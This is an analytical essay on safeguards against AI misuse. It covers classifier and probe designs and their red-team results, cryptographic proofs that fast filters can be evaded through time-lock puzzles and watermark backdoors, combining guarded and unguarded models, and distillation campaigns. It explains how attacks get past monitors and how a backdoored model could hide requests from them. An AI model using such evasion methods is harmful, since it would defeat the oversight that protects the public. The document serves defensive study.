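Many successful attacks exploited the fact that the input classifier read only the request and the output classifier read only the answer. A request could hide its meaning from the input classifier, or the answer could use disguised terms that the output classifier couldn't understand without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request.

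They also measured how much disguise reduces the model's performance. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 49% under one form of disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the guard may therefore reach a much less useful model. But the size of the drop depends on the disguise, and somebody may find one that reduces performance less than either of these.

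An exchange classifier takes more computing, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap check in front of it. This is a linear probe, which takes the activations the guarded model has already computed and gives them a score:

score(t) = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t from every layer of the network, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. During training, the software averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't get a whole answer flagged. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

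In the final system, the probe checked all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system judged those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four systems. An attack is high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

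| System | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

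The final system clearly needs much less extra computing than the older design, and Anthropic puts the amount at roughly 1%. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when the final system is compared with the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, and two of the intermediate systems refused fewer harmless queries than the final one.

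The gain in robustness is harder to judge because successful attacks were rare. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 such attacks in nearly a million queries, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence that reading both sides helps, although the prizes and questions changed between some rounds.

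No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The paid testers also found none for the third system in the table, but experts outside that programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. Their attack is the closest the study comes to testing an attacker with a capable model, and its success makes the final system's result less reassuring.

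OpenAI also screens in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues say its first stage detects a subject, such as biology, rather than signs of an attack.

### Ten million exchanges a day

Small error rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a hosted model handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones, it misses 5.

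Fewer than one flag in 100 is then correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take about 840 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Halving the false positive rate would still leave more than 50 false flags for every correct one.

The errors are also unevenly distributed. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An error rate of 0.1% across all users can therefore be a serious nuisance for a toxicologist even if nearly everyone else never notices it.

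### Fable 5 and the choice of a wide net

Anthropic accepted far more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It gave a small group of trusted organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a flagged request goes to a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, since a session can contain many queries and these safeguards also cover cybersecurity, but they clearly flagged much more.

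Sending requests to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive for the user. It also limits what the guarded system can do in the restricted subjects. In the system card for the June release, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, while Mythos 5 scores much higher on tasks such as exploit development.

The launch version blocked almost everything in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often in Anthropic's tests. Users could get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus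 5.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive threshold. The detailed rewriting of the rules suggests that a good part of it came from a better classifier.

The two-version arrangement continues in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps it for the November models, with an application process for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, so identity checks help distinguish them when a classifier can't.

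A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anyone misusing the model through that route would have needed no skill at evading classifiers.

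### What an equally capable attacker still lacks

A rival model can write and revise prompts, and it often gets past the refusal training of a target that is equally capable. But equal capability doesn't give the attacker a hosted classifier's weights, unlimited attempts against it, or anonymity.

An attacker who had the classifier's weights could test millions of variations in private and see how each one changed the score. Without the weights, the attacker has to send every test to the developer's servers, which usually return only a yes or a no. The attacker could build a substitute classifier, since Sharma and colleagues published the general method and example rules, and a capable rival model can generate the training data. Practising on the substitute would reduce the number of attempts needed against the original, but by how much depends on how closely their errors match. The probe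 would be much harder to imitate, because it reads activations that never leave the developer's servers.

The number of attempts matters most when each one has a small chance of success. If a classifier stops 95% of an attacker's attempts and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the developer closes each account after three flags, the chance that an account gets at least one answer past the classifier is 14%. The attacker would need about seven accounts to get one answer and about 63 to get ten.

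These figures depend heavily on the attacking model. If a better model raised the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 20%, an account would succeed 49% of the time, and the attacker would need about two accounts for one answer. Real attempts also aren't independent, because people learn from failures and can reuse a universal jailbreak once they find one. Query limits and bans therefore make the search slower and more difficult, and how much depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

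The base-rate problem also affects bans. Someone who has 50 harmless exchanges a day will have 1,500 in a month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that person has about a 19% chance of getting at least three flags that month, if errors occur at random. At 0.05%, the chance is about 4%. A company that banned everyone after three flags would lose many of its heaviest users, starting with scientists, so it has to review cases before banning anyone.

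Anthropic's post on the public challenge describes monitoring for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and misuse spread over several requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Customers with confidential data may reasonably dislike this.

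Investigation can be difficult even with good records. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. That description could also fit much legitimate biology.

### Repairing a classifier after a bypass

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

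The 99% refers to only one known technique. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks fail when attackers adapt to them. Attackers can try to adapt to each repair too, and each repair may frustrate users a little more.

The classifier's decisions help attackers adapt. Anthropic at first made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users, then apologised and made them visible. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means more false positives. Telling users why they were blocked is fairer to honest users, but it also gives attackers the same feedback that a watermark detector gives a forger.

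How much a bypass matters also depends on what other tools attackers have. When Anthropic checked the Amazon findings, it found that several weaker models, including some from other developers, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published after the redeployment, gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing beyond their existing tools.

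### A guard as strong as the attacker's model

Equal capability can also favour the defender. If the attacker has a rival model as good as the hosted one, the developer can use an equally good model as the guard. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that robustness rose consistently with size. The guard's task is also usually easier, since it only has to recognise a harmful exchange, while the attacker has to disguise one and still get a useful answer.

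The developer can also read the guarded model's activations, which an attacker with a different model can't do. A disguised request has to remain intelligible to the guarded model or the answer will be useless, so some trace of its real meaning probably has to appear inside the network. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Only 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attacks succeeded against the probe, but the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool a probe. The later tests are more relevant because the probe was part of the system being attacked.

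A strong guard's main expense is computing. If a guard as large as the guarded model read every exchange, it could nearly double the computing bill. If it read only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, it would add closer to 5.5%, which a developer could probably afford for its most dangerous model. But the strong guard would then never read an exchange that the probe had passed, so an attacker would need to fool only the probe, which is much simpler. Lowering the probe's threshold would send more traffic to the strong guard and raise the cost again.

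Some problems remain no matter how good the classifier is. Cryptographers have proved limits on filters that use less computing power than the model they guard. Someone can also collect answers that are individually harmless and combine them elsewhere. Even a stronger classifier can't identify a user's intentions from a question that researchers and attackers would phrase identically. In those cases, the developer has to check who is asking or refuse both, and with Fable 5, Anthropic has so far mostly sent both to a weaker model.

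## What cryptography proves about filters and evenly matched opponents

A filter that checks a hosted model's prompts or answers usually runs on a small fraction of the model's computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, because of this difference, a filter can miss harmful content no matter how it is trained. Their theorems concern filters that sit outside the model and can't see its weights.

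### A message that takes a set time to open

The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of calculation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, chooses a starting number r, and locks the message with

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. To open the puzzle, the solver squares r and takes the remainder, then does the same to the result, t times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers can't share the work.

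The maker has a shortcut because anyone who knows p and q can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. If n were 2,048 bits long and t were a billion, the solver would need a billion successive squarings, while the maker would need only a few thousand multiplications.

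Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own. Anyone who could factor n could use the puzzle maker's shortcut, so a fast factoring method would undermine this proof as well as break RSA signatures. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their argument works with those.

### Why a fast input filter can fail

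Theorem 1 states that for any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there is a model and a way of writing prompts that make it give harmful answers, and no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell those prompts from the innocent ones.

A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and someone with the same model can work backwards from a text to the numbers that produced it. In the proof, an attacker takes a model that writes innocent prompts and replaces its random numbers with a puzzle and a request encrypted with the puzzle's solution, both made to look random. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent one. The guarded model, which Ball and colleagues designed for the proof, recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter can also recover the numbers, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle,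 and without the solution the numbers look random. Christ and Gunn's undetectable watermark hides its signal in much the same way.

The prompt has to be long enough to hold all this. With a 2,048-bit n, the puzzle alone takes up about 4,000 bits. If each word carried 3 bits, the prompt would need more than 1,300 words.

"Much faster" is also a demanding condition. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some number below 1 that the proof doesn't specify. If ε were one half and t were a trillion, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps. The theorem doesn't settle what happens with a filter that is only ten times faster than the model.

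The attacker needs very little computing power, because puzzles are quick to make. Theorem 1 therefore applies whether or not the attacker has a model as good as the guarded one. It depends on how the guarded model compares with its own filter.

### A filter as strong as the model

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a filter that can run for as long as the model, because such a filter can open the puzzle and read the request. Ball and colleagues reply that this filter would also have to be aligned, and that it would make the guarded model redundant. They make the same point about a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard a less trustworthy AI with a trustworthy one that pursues no goals of its own. They ask why anyone would use the less trustworthy AI if the guard is just as intelligent.

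The claim about redundancy is the weaker part of the reply. A filter needs as much running time as the model to escape the theorem, but it doesn't need the same skills. For example, a model trained to recognise dangerous chemistry may be bad at writing software. A developer can also use a second copy of the guarded model as the filter, in which case neither copy is redundant. A probe that reads the guarded model's activations may provide much of the benefit with little extra compute, because the guarded model will already have solved the puzzle.

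In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) give this division of labour a formal basis. They pair a "creative" model, which proposes answers, with a "boring" one of similar complexity, which only accepts or rejects them. They prove that if the creative model reliably meets one requirement under attack and the boring one reliably checks another, the combination meets both. This is a good answer to the charge of redundancy, but not to the point about alignment, because the proof assumes a filter that already works under attack, and building one is the hard part.

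Aligning a filter is probably easier than aligning a model that can say anything, but a filter that is a second copy of the model it guards may share that model's blind spots. A filter that decodes a hidden request also has to read it, and the request could contain instructions meant to mislead the filter.

A filter gains nothing from being as strong as the model if the model is secretly working with the attacker. In Theorem 2, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In Theorem 3, the attacker uses the model's public key, which the filter also knows. Decrypting the hidden request now requires a secret key rather than more time, so these theorems apply to every filter that runs in a feasible amount of time, including filters far more powerful than the model. A company that runs a model it didn't train has more reason to worry about this than a developer guarding a model it trained.

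### Harm that a filter can't compute

An output filter sees both the prompt and the answer. Theorem 4 describes settings where it still can't catch what an input filter missed, even if it runs for longer than the model. For any model whose answers are varied enough, there is a second model, about as fast, and a measure of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful. No efficient filter can tell those answers from the first model's.

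The proof reuses the earlier construction. The second model hides a puzzle in the wording of its answer, and the measure of harm opens the puzzle and rates the answer by the puzzle's contents. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure while running, although both may have seen examples of harmful and harmless answers in training. Ball and colleagues think of the measure as the outside world, where the consequences of an answer eventually appear.

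The result depends on the assumption that the filter can't compute the harm. If it could, it could block the harmful answers, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. Villa and colleagues describe the construction as a covert channel between the model and the measure of harm, which works only because the measure can do something the filter can't.

Some real harms may be like this. A computer program could behave harmlessly until it had finished a very long calculation, and a filter with less time couldn't determine what the program would do next. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. The theorem seems much less relevant to a novice who wants instructions for making a weapon. The novice has to understand the answer, and a good filter can usually interpret anything a novice can understand.

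### A robust watermark makes an uncleanable prompt

A filter could also reword a prompt instead of accepting or rejecting it. This would defeat the construction in Theorem 1, because the model needs the exact words to recover the hidden numbers.

Theorem 5 shows a limit of this defence. Suppose an undetectable watermark survives a certain class of edits. An attacker can put the watermark on innocent-looking prompts, and a model built for the purpose can check every prompt for it and give a harmful answer whenever it finds it. If the filter makes only edits from that class, the watermark survives. The filter also can't reject the marked prompts without rejecting innocent ones, because it can't tell them apart. The formal version requires the attacker and the model to share the watermark's secret key, so this too is a kind of backdoor.

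Watermarks that are harder to remove therefore reveal more limits on filters of this kind. For example, a text watermark that survives the replacement of any word with a synonym proves that replacing words with synonyms won't clean every prompt.

Rewording removes most text watermarks now in use, so a defender could destroy many hidden signals by having a competent model reword incoming prompts. This wouldn't help against a harmful request in plain language, since a faithful rewording would keep the request. It could also spoil prompts where the exact wording matters, such as those containing code or quotations.

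### A watermark, a defence or an attack

The filter theorems compare a model with its guard. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, compare two opponents directly and measure each by the size of the largest computation it can carry out. They study classification tasks, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam, and prove that for every task that is learnable within the available resources, at least one of three things exists. (Strictly, the proof guarantees this for a certain share of problem sizes, not for all of them.)

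A *watermark* here is a test of who owns a model, not a mark in text. The owner releases a model and keeps a set of test questions that look like ordinary ones. Someone who trained a model independently can answer them with few errors, but someone who copied the owner's model can't. If the model's normal error rate is 1%, the cutoff for "few" is 2%.

An *adversarial defence* is a model with an alarm that ordinary questions rarely set off. Even if an attacker studies the model before choosing questions, either the model answers most of them correctly or the alarm goes off.

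A *transferable attack* is a way of producing questions that look ordinary but cause too many errors in any model a defender with the given resources could build. The attacker doesn't need to see the model first.

The required advantage differs among the three outcomes. In the table, S is the computing needed to learn the task, and the figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| What exists | Resources of the side that has it | Opponents it works against |
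|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | Up to about √S |
| Adversarial defence | S | Up to about √S |
| Transferable attack | S | Up to S |

The square root comes from the proof, which treats the contest as a game where each side picks a program of limited size. The best strategy is generally a random mixture of programs. Approximating that mixture well takes about as many programs as each program has parts, so the total size is about the square of one program's size.

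If both sides have resources S, only the third outcome still applies, and it favours the attacker. The theorem guarantees neither a watermark nor a defence against an equally resourced opponent, but it doesn't rule out such a defence. For tasks governed by sufficiently simple rules, the same paper constructs one that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

The paper's rule of thumb is that if a defence exists against an attacker limited to T calculations, T² calculations are enough to build it. A defender who used 10²⁶ calculations, as in a very large training run, would therefore be covered only against attackers limited to about 10¹³, which a single data-centre chip can do in well under a second.

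Attackers can sometimes win with fewer resources than the defender. The paper constructs a task in which half of the questions are encrypted in a form that a model can still compute with. The attacker finds a borderline question, where even good models tend to go wrong, and encrypts it so that the defender can't tell it is borderline. At an error rate of 1%, an attacker with roughly 100 units of resources can beat defenders with up to about 10,000. But the task falls outside the main theorem because each of its questions has many correct answers.

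### More computing after the question arrives

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) simplified the result. They prove that if one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, so the watermark is no longer needed as a third possibility. They consider either outcome good news, because a defender without a defence at least knows that trying harder with the same resources is pointless. However, the theorem doesn't determine which case applies to a particular task, and it guarantees nothing to either side when their resources are equal.

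They also studied tasks with many correct answers, which are closer to what a chatbot does. For one such task, under cryptographic assumptions, the attacker has no transferable attack and the defender can't build a fixed model that resists attack. But the defender can succeed by computing more after seeing the questions, which is a rare positive result against an equally matched attacker. If training uses resources S, about √S more at that stage is enough to hold off attackers who also have about S.

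In this task, each correct answer continues a long calculation that nobody can speed up. An attacker can feed a fixed model's answers back to it until the calculation reaches a point the model's training didn't prepare it for, then use encryption to make that point look like an ordinary question. A defender who can still calculate continues the calculation from there.

The result fits experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in which reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they were given more computing time. It supports those experiments only loosely, because the defence in the proof does a separate calculation without using the trained model. Nobody yet knows whether any classification task behaves the same way when the gap in resources is less than quadratic.

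### How much the contrived models matter

Ball and colleagues admit that their model, which looks for hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions in them, is contrived. No developer would knowingly build one, and the theorems prove only that such models exist. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), claims more than that, since a particular model and filter might have no hole of this kind.

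But the formal version of Theorem 1 is stronger than a bare existence claim, because it starts from almost any model and constructs a twin that gives the same answers to nearly all innocent prompts. Someone who can only test a model by asking it questions may be unable to tell which of the two it is. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to certifying that a fast external filter makes an untrusted model safe, even if most models are unlike the twin.

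Ball and colleagues also cite the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs that managed money on the Ethereum network, using a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical edge case. This is a reason not to be complacent, but it is weak evidence here because the Ethereum flaw was already present in programs people were using, while the model in the proof gets its flaw from its designers.

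Later experiments by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, are better evidence. They found that unmodified commercial chatbots were open to attack because the filters had fewer resources than the models. A guard with computing power comparable to the model's could detect the attacks, but with a far longer delay. The practical lesson of Theorem 1 therefore doesn't depend on the contrived model, although the experiments can't show that every fast filter would fail.

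A more recent proof applies even when the filter is as strong as the model. In June 2026 NIST announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had extended Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts that work, however. Vassilev recommends searching for them continually, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when one gets through, with the aim of making each new exploit require more resources than attackers have. A capable rival model would presumably reduce the resources needed, so defenders would have to search faster as attackers' models improve.

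## When an attacker turns to an unguarded model

Someone with an equally capable rival model that lacks a safeguard can use that model instead of the guarded one, like the pupil who turned to another company's chatbot. The request never reaches the guarded model's refusal training or classifiers, and the rival's text never carries the guarded model's watermark. Even a classifier that made no mistakes, or a watermark that survived every edit, would not affect what another company's model writes.

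An attacker who switches to another model needs one that lacks the safeguard, and other hosted models often have refusals, classifiers or watermarks of their own. An open-weight model is a more dependable substitute because whoever runs it can remove such safeguards. How long a hosted model's safeguards can keep a capability from people therefore depends largely on how far the best open-weight models lag behind it.

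### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best hosted one by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch also measured the gap in time. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading hosted model was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

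The "not clearly better" test is lenient. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the scores are uncertain enough that the models could be equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their best models.

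Two government bodies have made their own estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested overall capability, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for hacking, added in October.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | Overall capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
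| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Estimates of how far one model lags behind can differ by months depending on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. Opus 4.5 was only five months older, but CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

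The estimates show no clear trend either. AISI's has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier open-weight models. Epoch's overall estimate has grown slightly, from an average of three months for the period January 2023 to October 2025.

### Why the lag limits a safeguard

Suppose a hosted model acquires a dangerous skill in January and an open-weight model acquires it in May. Even perfect safeguards on the hosted model can withhold the skill for only four months, and weak ones may fail sooner. After May, the safeguards still stop people from misusing that company's service, but anyone who can run the open-weight model has access to the skill.

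The average lag applies only to skills that need the most capable models. Open-weight models could write a passable school essay years ago, so adding a new watermark to a hosted model doesn't delay anyone who wants an unmarked essay. Likewise, a hosted model's refusal doesn't delay an attacker if an older open-weight model can already answer the harmful request well.

The lag also measures only how long open-weight models took to match earlier hosted models, and today's best hosted models may take longer to match. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a hosted model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is weak evidence of how long open-weight models will take to gain the other nine points.

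### Using a guarded model to help a weaker one

An attacker whose open-weight model isn't good enough may still get help from the guarded one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied attackers who give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a guarded model, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that will comply. On 300 harmful programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded because it refused, and the open-weight Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on about 3% at most because it wasn't capable enough. Together they succeeded on 43%.

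Claude's safeguards didn't fail in these experiments. The model answered harmless questions, as its developer intended, so better refusal training wouldn't have helped.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as either model improves, though in this test the weaker model mattered much more. With Llama 2 70B, replacing the smallest Claude 3 model with the largest, Opus, raised the success rate only from 39% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. With Opus, replacing a 13-billion-parameter Llama with Llama 2 70B raised the rate from 4% to 43%. The results were judged by GPT-4 rather than human experts, and all these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

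That method needs the guarded model's help with every task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, needed it only once, as a source of training examples. They collected a guarded model's answers to several thousand harmless scientific questions and used them to fine-tune open-weight models that no longer refused requests. Then they tested the models on eight harmful tasks in a related subject, and calculated

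share of the gap recovered = (tuned − original) / (strong − original)

Here "original" and "tuned" are the open-weight model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and "strong" is the guarded model's score without its safeguards. If these were 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0, fine-tuning would have recovered 40% of the gap between the original and strong scores.

When fine-tuned on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% and a model with 8 billion parameters recovered 25%. Fine-tuning on textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers gave little or no improvement, so the gain came from the guarded model's answers and not from the extra training alone.

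With answers from the newer Claude Opus 4, the same Llama model recovered 71% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The share of the gap to Opus 4's own score is presumably smaller. Still, the result means that every improvement in hosted models can make open-weight models already in circulation more dangerous. A developer who tests an open-weight model before release can't know how much it will gain from guarded models that don't exist yet.

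The safeguards reduced the attacker's gain. Tuning on harmful answers, which the safeguards are meant to block, recovered 51%, while tuning on similar harmless ones recovered 34%. However, the newer model's harmless answers were more useful to the attacker than the older model's harmful ones. Adding output classifiers made almost no difference once the researchers found harmless questions that the classifiers would let through. The tuned model recovered 49% with the classifiers and 47% without them, even though the classifiers were strict enough to block nearly all ordinary questions in the related subject.

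These percentages measure the quality of written answers, not anyone's ability to cause harm. Another AI model graded the answers. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 88% of the pairs they compared, but it detected only about half of the errors researchers had planted. Some of those errors could make an entire answer useless, so recovering 40% of the score gap doesn't bring an attacker 40% closer to success.

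Answers from more distant sciences recovered only 7–17%, so a developer might need to restrict only a narrow band of harmless material. But honest students and researchers need that material, so Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting users instead of blocking everyone.

### Copying a model through its answers

AI companies can use the same approach on a far larger scale to train a general-purpose rival. This is also distillation, but without permission, because the leading US companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

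In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. That report also notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to such copying since early 2025.

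US security agencies made similar accusations that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the US agencies by calling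 the claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

Some outside researchers are also unconvinced. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claims about Moonshot's latest model, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Two months later, the US agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained the model on data from Claude Fable 5.

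Anthropic has fairly detailed evidence of large-scale copying, including payment records, network addresses and account data that led to particular staff. But outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The benefit of the copying is much less certain, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying improved the resulting models.

Anthropic accuses Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, of copying the hacking skills of leading US models. If the accusation is true, copying may have shortened the hacking lags in the table, and preventing it could keep hosted safeguards useful for longer.

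Copies don't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic also says its research found that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about the dangerous subject. This seems to conflict with the weak results that Kaunismaa and colleagues got with answers about sciences far from the dangerous subject. The amount of data could explain the difference. Their main experiments used about 5,000 answers, while Alibaba's campaign collected about 30,000 times as many exchanges, and general reasoning skill may transfer only with that much data.

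### What developers do to prevent copying

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is especially valuable for training another model. Anthropic therefore withholds the full reasoning from users, but the accused laboratories still recovered some of it. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed, and then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

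Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new methods reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens extracted. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the defences wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may have to pay for a legitimate request that Anthropic blocks.

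This is the best published evidence for any of the countermeasures. Even so, a 99% cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave about 1.5 million exchanges. Hiding the reasoning also leaves the answers visible, and Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only ordinary answers.

Detecting accounts is harder to evaluate. A single request often looks innocent, so the developer has to find patterns across many accounts. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Laboratories also buy saved conversations from companies that resell access to Claude, and banning an account can't retrieve conversations already sold. Someone who wants only 5,000 answers might need just one account and would leave no pattern across accounts.

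The US agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. There is little public evidence that this works, and the agencies warn that the laboratories check the quality of what they collect. The system could also wrongly flag honest customers, who would then get worse answers without knowing it. That is arguably more harmful than a refusal.

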